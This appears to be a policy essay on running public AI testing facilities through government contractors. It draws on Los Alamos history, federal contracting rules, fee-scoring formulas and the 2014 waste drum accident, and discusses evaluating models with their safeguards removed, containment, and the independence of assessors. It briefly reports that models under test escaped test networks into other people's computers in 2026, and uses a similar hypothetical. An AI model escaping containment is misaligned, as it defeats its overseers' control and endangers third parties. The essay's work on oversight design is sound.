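# Safety culture and accountability in contractor-run public AI testing facilities

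## What a contractor-run public laboratory is

A contractor-run public laboratory is a research or testing site that a government owns and an outside organisation runs under contract. Officials call the arrangement government-owned, contractor-operated. According to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), the government decides what it needs, pays for the work and owns the buildings, while the contractor runs the laboratory and works with the government on solutions. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) operate this way, as do most of the country's other large energy and physics laboratories.

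The Department of Energy, which owns these laboratories along with various plants and storage sites, spent almost $19 billion through 22 such contracts in fiscal 2015, close to three-quarters of its total spending that year. These figures come from *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The federal definition of this kind of contract covers a "testing establishment" as well as a research laboratory, so a public facility that tests AI models would fit its wording.

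The sponsor is the agency that owns or funds the facility and signs the contract. The operator is the outside organisation that employs the staff and runs the facility. The outside overseers are the legislature, its auditors, safety regulators and expert committees, which have no part in the contract but can inspect, question or embarrass both the sponsor and the operator. The sponsor usually keeps a site office inside the laboratory, and the officials there are part of the sponsor even if they feel independent of it. An AI testing facility also involves the developer, the company whose model is being tested. The government owns the dangerous material at a weapons laboratory, but at an AI testing facility the developer owns it and probably has a planned launch date.

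### How it began at Los Alamos

In 1942 the Manhattan Project, the US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs, needed a single place to design the weapon. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, wanted a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but the physicists he most needed objected. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, who were working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought a military environment was bad for research, according to OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos*, a Department of Energy history. Groves partly gave way in February 1943, promising that the laboratory would stay civilian until at least the following January, after which its scientists would become officers. Bacher joined and promised to resign the day the laboratory became military, but it stayed civilian.

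The University of California became the employer for the civilian half of this bargain. The government owned the site, the buildings and the equipment, and the university supplied the employees and managers (Sandia National Laboratories, *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*). Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, suggests that the contract was an afterthought, because the project already had its site, machines and scientists by the time anyone drew one up. Nobody told the regents, the university's governing board, what the laboratory was for. Their secretary, Robert Underhill, was told only that it would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. For security reasons, the university had no representative on site with as much authority as the director or the military commander.

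After the war the university gave notice. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, replied that the work "must continue in operation without interruption" and asked for another year. Historians disagree about how hard the university tried to leave. Dale and Moy (2000) wrote in *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* that it had few scruples about staying. Seidel concluded from the university's own correspondence that the regents never meant to carry on, which seems the better-supported account. In his account, they changed their minds because Ernest Lawrence, the university's most powerful physicist, wanted the Commission's money for a new particle accelerator. Underhill wanted everyone to understand that the university was "simply lending a name". Nearly half a century later, Seidel still judged that the university supplied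 purchasing and personnel services but did not meaningfully direct the work.

The founding example of the model is rather weak, because for a long time hardly anyone at the operator named in the contract was in charge of anything.

### Why governments kept it

The first attraction of using contractors was easier hiring. Groves had a "big problem in getting good people", because civilian scientists could choose their jobs and most already had war work. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission could legally have turned the laboratories into ordinary government ones. It chose not to, Dale and Moy explain, mainly because the scientists preferred the freedom and salaries of universities and industry. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) treats this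 as a source of flexibility, but in the early 1960s the House Appropriations Committee found that contracts with nonprofits were often "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales". The hiring argument is now being made for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* notes that new PhDs at AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap that covers nearly all government workers.

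The next reason was scientific independence. Many of these laboratories have the status of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a body that the government funds and an outside operator runs, under special limits on its other work. An FFRDC gets unusual access to government and company secrets. In exchange, federal purchasing rules require it to act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, to stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and to disclose its activities fully to its sponsor. It is less clear how independent such a body can be, since an operator with only one customer has an obvious reason to please that customer. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), which President Kennedy had requested, found that a nonprofit could be independent of both government and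 market "if strongly led". It left open whether a corporation that receives all its money from the government is a public body or a private one.

An FFRDC also provides continuity, because its contract runs for up to five years and the sponsor can renew it repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2020 that the operator of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had worked under the same contract since 1964. The work can also continue after the operator changes. The University of California's *UC National Laboratories* reports that the university ran Los Alamos alone until 2006, then as part of a joint company until 2018, when a second joint company, Triad National Security, took over. Long tenure lets a laboratory build up expertise that would be lost under a two-year contract, but it also reduces competition. GAO found that about half of the Department of Energy's 2015 spending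 under these contracts went through awards with no competition or a single bidder.

Department officials told GAO that another reason for using these contracts is that they are less of a burden to manage and need fewer federal staff.

### The sponsor's information problem

Fewer federal staff means fewer people who can tell whether the operator is doing a good job. The operator's employees do the daily work, and the sponsor sees a small part of it, often through documents that the operator wrote. The sponsor must still rate the work, pay for it and decide whether to renew the contract. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. It comes with the arrangement because the sponsor hires an operator largely for knowledge that the sponsor lacks.

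In 1962 the Bureau of the Budget argued that government needs enough technical competence of its own to keep outside advice from becoming "de facto technical decisionmaking". It noted that officials in charge of large research programmes often earned substantially less than the contractor staff who carried out parts of them. The freedom over pay that helps an operator staff its laboratory can therefore leave the sponsor short of technical staff. The Bureau also observed that each decision to contract out work could make sense on its own, while together such decisions left the government unable to manage its own research.

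Before an agency sets up a federally funded research and development centre, federal rules require it to have the expertise to review the centre's performance. In practice, the Department of Energy relies partly on the operator's internal audits and contractor assurance system, which the operator uses to find, report and fix its own failings. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that sponsors the weapons laboratories, had not fully worked out how its officials should use information from such systems.

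In July 2012, the operator of Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee run under the same kind of contract, concluded that the equipment for a new uranium building would not fit inside the building as designed. Fixing this would add $540 million to the cost. In its own analysis, the sponsor identified project oversight as one of the four causes. The sponsor later added federal staff, and its officials said this led to closer supervision.

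More supervision is not always better, though. The National Research Council committee that visited the three weapons laboratories found scientists spending their time on approvals to work at home or buy office supplies. It interpreted the growing attention to such details as a symptom of the government's declining trust in the laboratories. An official can check a purchase order without knowing any physics, but judging an experiment requires technical expertise. Judging an AI evaluation will too, and expertise in AI may be out of date within a year.

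### Safety culture and accountability

Because the sponsor cannot watch everything, much depends on how the operator's staff behave when unsupervised, which is the subject of safety culture. The standard definition in the nuclear field comes from the 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors. It defines safety culture as the core values and behaviours that follow when an organisation's leaders and staff together commit to putting safety ahead of "competing goals", so as to protect people and the environment. The Department of Energy, which sponsors the weapons laboratories, uses the same wording in *Nuclear Safety Culture*.

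The important words are "competing goals". According to an NRC brochure, safety culture is tested when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. In AI testing, for example, a developer might want to release its model on Thursday when a technician finds an unexplained connection out of the test network that will take until Monday to trace. The safety culture is how the technician, and then the technician's manager, respond.

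Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. An operator is not accountable in this sense if it files thorough reports that its sponsor never acts on, or if it loses part of its fee without ever having to explain what went wrong. The operator owes this duty to the sponsor, and the sponsor owes it to the legislature and the public. The Bureau of the Budget held that officials answerable to the President and Congress must themselves decide what work to do, supervise it and evaluate the results, and cannot hand these tasks to a contractor.

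Safety culture and accountability can work against each other. Staff who expect punishment for every error have good reason to keep quiet about errors, and then the sponsor knows even less.

### What an AI testing facility does

The US government's public tester is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. By May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the department's measurement and standards institute. Its position has since become less certain. In November its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for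 AI safety* (2026). The same wire story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, or AISI. Both are government bodies that do their testing in-house, so using a contractor would be a change for either.

Suppose a sponsor wants to know whether a new model could help someone with little training make a toxic chemical. The evaluation would run roughly like this, with invented numbers:

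1. The facility and the developer agree on the question and on access. The developer hands over the model or opens a private connection to it. Developers frequently give the US tester versions with reduced or removed safeguards, NIST reports. An ordinary version might simply refuse to answer, and a refusal reveals little about what the model knows.
2. Staff set up containment, the technical and human barriers that keep the model from affecting anything outside the test.
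3. They choose a test set. One recent example is DualChem, a set of chemistry tests from the data company Scale AI, which should help agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry; FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers its release. Once questions become public, later models may meet them in training, which is a reason to hold some back. A separate NIST programme grades models on exclusive data, as reported by Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.
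4. They run the test many times and try to get the model's best work out of it. Say it answers 40 of 100 questions correctly at first, and 70 after a week of better prompts and added tools. The 70 is closer to what a determined criminal would get.
5. They compare the score with a baseline. If untrained people with a search engine score 65, the model adds little. If they score 20, it adds a lot.
6. They write the risk finding, the facility's stated conclusion about what the model can do and how dangerous that is. It goes to the developer and the sponsor, and sometimes to the public.

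### Unsafe testing and unreliable findings

Such a facility can cause harm while it tests. A dangerous answer may leak, or a model with its safeguards off may get out of the test network and into other people's computers, as models under test did in several incidents in 2026. The facility can also run a test safely and issue a wrong finding. In the example above, a team might have called the model harmless if it had stopped at 40 correct answers, or raised a false alarm if it had skipped the baseline.

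Measuring a model accurately can conflict with containing it. Testers can measure a model's abilities more accurately if they remove its safeguards and give it tools, but this makes the test more dangerous. A model without tools or network access is easier to contain, but may look less capable than it is.

The nuclear record is the most relevant to unsafe testing. In the late 1980s it became clear that the weapons programme and its contractor-run laboratories had operated for decades with what Dale and Moy call "negligent disregard for environmental protection and occupational health and safety". The sponsor and operator of an AI testing facility would have the same relationship as those in the weapons programme, with the same gap in knowledge between them, so the lessons should apply reasonably well even though the hazard is different.

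They apply much less well to unreliable findings. Contaminated soil can still be measured later and an injured worker can testify, but a wrong risk finding may leave no trace until somebody misuses the model. Until then, the developer, the operator and perhaps the sponsor may all be content with it. A laboratory with a spotless accident record can still produce bad measurements. The useful evidence on unreliable findings comes from fields where a second laboratory repeats the work or an examiner slips in a sample with a known answer, and from cases where whoever paid for a result also influenced it.

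## Choosing the operator and its legal form

A sponsor has four realistic ways to get a public AI testing facility. It can expand a government unit that employs its own testers, like the ones in the United States and Britain. It can create a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) and hire a university or nonprofit to run it. It can hire a group of companies to run the facility, as the Department of Energy did at Los Alamos and Livermore. Or it can leave the testing to private organisations and only decide which are fit to do it.

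The second and third options overlap. FFRDC status belongs to the laboratory, and the federal rule *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* allows a university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm to run such a laboratory. Los Alamos kept the status when a commercial consortium took over. The sponsor therefore has to decide whether it wants FFRDC status and, separately, what kind of organisation to hire.

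| | Pay and hiring | Source of money | Legal duties | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government unit | Federal pay cap, slow hiring | Its own agency | Civil service law; the agency head answers to the legislature | Already running, but slow to grow |
| FFRDC under a university or nonprofit | Few federal pay limits | Mainly one sponsor | Public interest, no conflicts of interest, full disclosure to the sponsor | About 18 months |
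| Commercial consortium | Few federal pay limits | The sponsor, plus the parent companies' other customers | The contract, and the FFRDC duties if the facility has that status | Probably as long as a new FFRDC |
| Accredited private testers | Market pay | Usually the developer | Accreditation rules and a contract with the developer | Quickest, because the testers already exist |

Hiring is the weak point of a government unit. Senior researchers at AI companies earn at least five times the federal pay cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and some own shares that make government employment awkward. An operator avoids most federal pay limits, but it still spends public money and is unlikely to offer five times a government salary. The Federation expects researchers to accept lower pay in return for the freedom to publish and to work on fundamental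 problems, and notes that many top industry researchers have looked for university posts despite drastically lower pay. That seems plausible for research on how to measure AI, but less so for a facility whose daily work involves classified tests and developers' secrets, because its staff could publish little of that work.

### The rules for creating an FFRDC

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing code, sets the conditions for creating an FFRDC (48 CFR 35.017). The government is rewriting that code. Nearly all agencies already use shorter model texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), and the Department of Defense (DoD) switched its contracting officers to the new text on research contracts in February 2026. In September, the government proposed making the rewrite permanent, with no date for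 a final rule. The old and new versions set nearly the same conditions, so a sponsor can plan around either.

*35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC* requires the sponsor to first ensure that existing sources "cannot effectively meet" its special research or development needs. This is becoming harder to show for AI testing, since the government's own testers have already completed dozens of evaluations and the number of private testers is growing. A sponsor would probably have to argue that the government cannot hire enough testers and that private testers depend on developers' money.

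The government must have enough expertise to judge the centre's work, but the rule does not specify how many staff or what level of skill that takes, so it is easy to satisfy on paper. The requirement may be the most important condition for an AI testing facility, because a sponsor that cannot recognise a bad evaluation will have to accept whatever risk finding it receives.

*35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires a written agreement between the government and the centre, which must bar the centre from competing with other organisations for most federal contracts. The agreement must also specify whether the centre may work for anyone besides its sponsor and, if so, for whom. The codified text lists profit-making organisations among the possible outside customers, and the rewrite drops them from its examples but does not prohibit work for them. A sponsor that wants to keep developers' money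 out of the facility therefore has to write that into the agreement.

Both versions forbid organisational conflicts of interest, but neither defines them in its FFRDC provisions. Suppose a university runs the facility while its computer science department has a large research grant from a developer. The sponsor and the university could disagree in good faith about whether that is a conflict, and it would be much better to resolve this before the first test than after a disputed finding.

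Before each renewal of the agreement, the sponsor must review whether the need still exists, whether other sources could meet it, how well the centre has performed and kept its independence, whether its management is cost-effective, and whether it still meets the founding conditions. The head of the agency makes the final decision. *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text, keeps these requirements.

These conditions for founding or renewing a centre do not mention safety. A sponsor could follow every FFRDC rule and still open a facility with no containment standard, so the contract or a separate law has to impose one.

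### The National AI Laboratory proposal

The Federation of American Scientists has the most developed plan for an AI laboratory of this kind. It wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory as an FFRDC. Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, had earlier proposed a federal testbed for the AI models that agencies buy to provide public services. The Federation's laboratory would have a much wider role. It would develop the science of measuring AI models, help the United States lead on international standards, find and reduce security risks, and supply technical advice on export controls. It would also evaluate new models regularly and respond quickly to urgent developments.

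The Federation offers two options, a pilot and a full laboratory. The pilot, called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is around $186,000 per employee, including offices and equipment. A laboratory that paid close to industry salaries could hire far fewer people on the same budget.

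The laboratory would need less computing than a leading AI company because it would mostly test models that others had already trained. The Federation expects this testing to cost millions of dollars a year in computing, whereas training a model on the scale of the leading companies can cost tens or hundreds of millions.

The timetable is tight. The Federation wants the laboratory within two years and notes that recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to set up. Commerce's own National Cybersecurity FFRDC went from first notice in April 2013 to a signed contract in September 2014. At that pace, a notice in January 2027 would produce a contract in June 2028, and testing would start only after that. The rewritten rules help only a little, because the notice period was never most of the delay. They replace three public notices over 90 days with one notice at least 90 days before the contract action,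 and they waive that notice if a law requires the centre.

CAISSI, which the proposal calls by its earlier name, CAISI, would supply the government expertise that the rules require. It would oversee the laboratory, judge its work and exchange staff with it. This is the weakest part of the plan. The Federation wants an FFRDC largely because federal hiring rules keep CAISSI from recruiting the people it needs, yet CAISSI would still have to recruit enough of them to judge the laboratory. Given its present size and lack of a permanent leader, it could perhaps supervise the pilot, but supervising 700 people looks unrealistic without a large increase in its own staff.

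The laboratory's purposes also conflict, because the Federation wants it both to promote the adoption of American AI products abroad and to identify their security risks. If its testers found that a leading American model gave real help with a toxic chemical, a month before the Commerce Secretary was due to present that model to a foreign government, they would know that their sponsor preferred a favorable result. A testing facility should have no duty to promote what it tests, and another part of the department could easily do the export work.

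The Federation acknowledges several ways FFRDCs go wrong, including missions that gradually expand, renewals without a proper look at alternatives, and sponsors who micromanage. On micromanagement, it cites a panel of experts who thought the best sponsors set research objectives and let the laboratory choose its methods. That advice is sensible for research but incomplete for dangerous testing, where the sponsor needs a say in some methods, such as whether a model with its safeguards removed runs on a computer connected to the internet.

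The pilot still looks like the better start, mainly because the government might be able to supervise it. However, it could not scale down containment in proportion to its size, because a model that escapes from a team of 30 can do as much damage as one that escapes from a team of 700.

### Existing centres as assessors

A quicker route would use existing FFRDCs. Mingyan Liu proposes this in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo about Executive Order 14409. The order created a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu objects that no outside party with technical expertise can catch mistakes, and wants the Department of Defense to designate FFRDCs as independent assessors. Cleared federal agencies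 would still make the final decision.

Liu names four candidates: a security engineering centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Adding an assessor would take time and money, but Liu considers this manageable because these centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

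The time saved depends on what the existing centres' agreements allow. An FFRDC may only do work that fits its purpose, and changing its basic purpose requires the same steps as founding a new one. Cyber testing for the Department of Defense probably fits, but general testing of AI models for Commerce may not. The Federation argued in the National AI Laboratory proposal that the Software Engineering Institute was too focused on defence for that job. The two proposals also conflict, because the stronger the case that existing centres can test frontier models, the harder it is for Commerce to show the unmet need that would justify a new one.

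Liu also argues that these centres "hold no stake" in whether a model receives the frontier designation, because limits on their outside work keep them from relying on developers' money. That independence is an advantage over a tester whom the developer pays, but it does not show that the centres have no stake at all.

Liu considers it an advantage that the centres already work with the agencies that run the assessment, but this relationship also gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing those agencies. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of Defense, the centres' sponsor, so a centre that overruled the agency would be contradicting part of the department that pays for its work. The department also uses AI models and may want a particular one approved quickly.

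The parent organisation is another reason. The ban on competing for federal contracts covers the FFRDC but need not cover its parent university or nonprofit, or the parent's other branches. A parent could hold AI contracts elsewhere in government, or accept research funding from a developer, while its FFRDC assessed that developer's model. Nothing in the memo shows that any of the four has such a conflict, but FFRDC status alone cannot rule one out. A sponsor should therefore ask each parent for a full list of its AI funding before appointing its centre.

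### Who would test under the bills before Congress

By early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress, and they differed on whether the government should do the testing itself. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three had a similar structure, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models.

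The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before release but leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on such organisations, and would set no binding federal safety standards.

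Developers have been more enthusiastic about outside testers. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, combined independent audits with duties that varied with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A senior OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Politico reported that Anthropic had drafted its own bill, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results (relayed in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc,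 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

Others want a larger public role. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that proposes a federal role in AI safety testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked for mandatory, independent audits under government standards but did not specify who should conduct them (ARI, 2026).

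A private market for safety audits may be established before Congress decides. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to audits so that developers could not pick their own.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills gives the testing to a contractor-run laboratory. Such a laboratory could still serve as a technical base for the government's evaluators under the SAFE AI Act. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start, about as long as setting up an FFRDC. An FFRDC would fit less easily under the other two bills, because FFRDCs must not use their privileged access to compete with the private sector. A facility that offered developers the same audits as private testers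 might break that rule. It would be less likely to do so if it checked the private testers' work or ran classified tests that they cannot.

### Whether nonprofit or public operation protects safety

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so it seems less likely than a company to save money at the expense of safety. The University of California, a public university, is the obvious test case. While it ran Los Alamos and Livermore alone, its annual fee for each was less than $10 million, according to the National Research Council. Yet both laboratories belonged to the weapons programme that Dale and Moy described as having long neglected health and the environment. A public operator and a modest fee were evidently not enough to prevent that neglect. But commercial contractors worked in the same programme, and Dale and Moy's account of the whole programme does not show whether the university did better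 or worse than the contractors.

The change to commercial consortia in the 2000s allows a closer comparison, although of scientific management rather than accidents. The university remained a partner in both consortia, alongside Bechtel and other engineering companies. The sponsor raised annual fees to about $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore to attract industrial bidders. Some scientists feared that managers would pursue the fee at the expense of research.

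The National Research Council committee asked repeatedly for specific examples and received none. Many of the most serious management problems existed at all three weapons laboratories, including Sandia, which had kept the same commercial operator, so the committee concluded that the new contracts had not caused them. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that an operator's legal form matters less than its relationship with the sponsor. The committee relied heavily on interviews, and the laboratory directors who told it that they put the public interest first had a strong incentive to say so.

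When the legal form changed, Los Alamos became liable for a state tax that the university had not had to pay, and employees at both laboratories abruptly lost their status as university staff. Livermore's director estimated the added overhead there at $130 million, while the committee estimated $70 million. These estimates are roughly 11 and 6 percent of the $1.15 billion that Livermore received from the Department of Energy for science and engineering in 2010. The laboratory's federal overseers said that lower government contributions to the university's pension system offset much of the increase. A sponsor choosing a commercial operator should expect at least some extra cost, and should not rely on either legal form alone to deliver safety.

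Direct public operation removes the fee but not the pressure, because a minister can want a result before a summit as badly as a company wants one before a launch. It also removes a layer of outside scrutiny. When government staff run the tests, the agency that should investigate a mistake may be the one that made it, and it has no operator to penalise or replace. Liu's complaint about the National Security Agency setting a standard and then applying it is about public operation.

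The strongest argument for having a nonprofit operate an AI testing facility is that it can hire people the government cannot and refuse money a commercial tester would need. Safety has to come from specific duties on the operator and a sponsor with the staff to enforce them.

### What the founding document must settle

Most of the weaknesses above come from matters that the standard rules leave open. The law or agreement that creates the facility should settle them before the sponsor invites bids:

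1. What the facility is for. Its purpose should be narrow enough to tell its work apart from that of private testers, and should exclude promoting AI products or exports.
2. Whether safety takes priority over schedule. The document should require a containment standard before the first dangerous test, and add safety to the review that precedes each renewal.
3. Who in government will judge the work. It should name the unit, set a minimum number of qualified staff, and delay the opening until those people are in post.
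4. Whose money the operator may accept. A ban on developers' money should cover the facility itself, and the parent organisation should have to disclose all its AI contracts, grants and investments.
5. What counts as a conflict of interest, and who decides. The operator should not be the judge of its own case.
6. Who makes the final decision about a model. The facility can state what the model does and how dangerous it is, but an official answerable to the legislature should decide whether to block it.
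7. Who owns the test sets, software and records. The FFRDC rules require clear ownership of capital assets when an agreement ends, and at an AI testing facility the unpublished test questions and the logs of past tests may be worth more than the building.

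## Setting the operator's fee and penalties

Once it has chosen an operator, the sponsor has to decide how to pay it and what it should lose when something goes wrong. At the US nuclear weapons laboratories, the government reimburses the operator's costs, including salaries, equipment and overheads, so the operator risks hardly any of its own money. The government also pays a fee, which for a commercial operator is profit. These fees ranged from 1 to 7 percent of a site's budget, according to *Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture* (2017), an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. For an AI laboratory with a budget of $130 million, the size that the Federation of American Scientists had in mind, the fee would be between $1.3 million and $9.1 million a year.

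The fee usually has two parts. The operator receives the fixed fee whatever its score. The at-risk fee, which contracts also call award fee or incentive fee, depends on the sponsor's yearly rating:

Fee = F + A × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

F is the fixed fee, and A is the maximum at-risk fee the operator can earn. Each w is the share of A that the sponsor assigns to one goal, and the shares add up to 1. Each s is the operator's score on that goal, from 0 to 1.

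Suppose an AI testing facility has a fixed fee of $2 million and an at-risk fee of up to $4 million. The sponsor gives a weight of 50 percent to completing evaluations on time, 20 percent to scientific quality, 20 percent to safety and 10 percent to leadership. During the year, a model under test gets out of the test network and into a third party's computer. The sponsor scores safety at 40 percent, timeliness at 95 percent, and quality and leadership at 90 percent each. The weighted score is 82.5 percent, so the operator earns $3.3 million of the at-risk fee and collects $5.3 million of a possible $6 million in total. It would have collected $5.7 million with a safety score of 90 percent, and almost $5 million with a safety score of zero.

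Real scorecards work in much the same way. The latest one for Los Alamos is the *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) from the laboratory's sponsor, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). NNSA used it to rate the current operator, Triad National Security, for the year to September 2025.

| Goal | At-risk fee available | Score | Fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $9.96 million | 90% | $8.96 million |
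| Global nuclear security | $2.85 million | 93% | $2.65 million |
| Science and technology | $2.85 million | 98% | $2.79 million |
| Operations, including worker safety | $4.27 million | 85% | $3.63 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.27 million | 75% | $3.20 million |
| Leadership | $4.27 million | 93% | $3.97 million |
| Total | $28.46 million | 89% | $25.20 million |

The operations goal covers worker safety along with security, finance, legal work, computing and purchasing. NNSA reported many safety incidents across the site, including electric shocks, and repeated failures to cut off power before work began. It still scored operations at 85 percent and found "no significant issues in performance". If NNSA had halved that score, Triad would have lost about $1.8 million, or 7 percent of the fee it earned.

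### The 2014 waste drum accident

This system faced its hardest test in 2014, when a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt bed more than 2,000 feet below southern New Mexico. The laboratory had been storing transuranic waste (rags, tools and residues contaminated with plutonium and similar elements) in tents. In 2011 a wildfire came within about three and a half miles of them. The Department of Energy and the state then agreed that the laboratory would ship 3,706 cubic metres of the waste to the repository by June 2014.

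Ialenti (2021), in *Drum breach*, used documents and 68 interviews to reconstruct what followed. The department offered the operator, a joint company of the University of California, Bechtel and other firms, large bonuses for meeting the deadlines. Two managers recalled that Bechtel also offered senior directors personal bonuses. A subcontractor, EnergySolutions, staffed the building where workers repacked the waste, and many of the new recruits had little or no experience with radioactive material. By the end of fiscal 2012 the laboratory had made 230 shipments against a target of 184.

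The drums contained nitrate salts, which can feed a fire if they meet something that burns. In March 2012, scientists halted the repacking because workers were soaking up liquid with an organic absorbent, and they recommended zeolite, an inorganic clay. EnergySolutions supervisors hurriedly wrote a new procedure that called for "an organic absorbent" but gave zeolite as an example, and the laboratory's managers approved it. A subcontractor at the repository raised the contradiction, was told it was a typo, and assumed that the workers knew to use clay. From September 2012, the workers used Swheat Scoop, a cat litter made from wheat, along with an organic acid neutraliser that also reacted with the salts. Some workers reported coloured smoke and foaming, but the supervisors did not stop the work.

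Late on 14 February 2014, one of the drums burst underground. A technical team convened by the Department of Energy (2015) concluded that the contents had reacted and given off heat, which drove further reactions until gas forced off the lid. The ventilation system switched to filters, but a faulty damper let a little radioactive material reach the surface. Managers took about ten hours from the first alarm to move some 150 surface workers to a safe place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cause of New Mexico nuclear waste accident remains a mystery* (2014). Accounts differ on whether 21 or 22 people received radiation doses, but all the doses were far below the occupational limits. The repository closed for nearly three years, and waste backed up at weapons sites across the country. Los Alamos also missed the June deadline.

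Ialenti gives more weight to the hurry than to the popular explanation that a supervisor misheard "inorganic" as "an organic" in a meeting, because the hurry explains why nobody caught the mistake. He interviewed people at least three years later, when everyone knew the outcome and some had an obvious interest in blaming a subcontractor. But the flawed procedure and its approval do not depend on anyone's memory, and they fit his account well. It is harder to say how much of the hurry came from the fee, because the governor's wish to have the waste gone and the fear of another fire added to it as well as the bonuses.

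### How the operators lost their fees

NNSA's *FY 2014 Performance Evaluation Plan (PEP)* (2013) divided the Los Alamos at-risk fee equally among five objectives, worth about $8 million each. It listed meeting the waste agreement with the state as one of the outcomes under science, and improving the laboratory's safety culture as one under operations. Failing at either could limit the fee.

After the accident, NNSA scored operations at zero, science and leadership at 30 percent each, other security work at 80 percent, and weapons work at 87 percent, according to the trade report *PERs Highlight Very Different Years for Los Alamos, Livermore in FY 2014* (Jacobson, 2015). These scores were worth $18.2 million in fees. With a fixed fee of $17.1 million and $6.25 million for work for other agencies, the operator would have received about $41.6 million in the year its waste closed the country's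 only repository of this kind, or two-thirds of the $63.4 million maximum.

NNSA avoided that result by using a separate power. It declared a "first degree" performance failure, a category for failures with clean-up and repair costs above $2.5 million, according to its notice, quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* (2014). It then cancelled both the $18.2 million and the fixed fee. The operator kept the $6.25 million but lost a contract extension it had already earned.

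The Department of Energy's *FY14 Fee Determination Scorecard* shows that the repository's operator earned $659 for each cubic metre of ordinary transuranic waste it put underground. Almost a third of its maximum fee depended on the volume of waste, and about 6 percent on the environment, safety and health. The department found that the operator's maintenance, radiation protection and nuclear safety programmes were all ineffective before the accident, but still gave it half marks for safety. Under the ordinary scoring, the company earned $1.43 million of a possible $8.19 million. Officials then used a conditional payment clause to cut that by a quarter, and later by half. The company won back $53,219 for recovery work and ended up with $561,266.

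The operator at Los Alamos lost $57 million, about $35 million of it for the first-degree failure and the rest through its ordinary scores. The repository's operator had lost most of its fee before officials used the clause, but mainly for missing targets for waste volume, maintenance and other work. It lost only about $256,000 for its half marks on safety. A sponsor that copies only the scoring formula would give up its strongest penalty for a serious accident.

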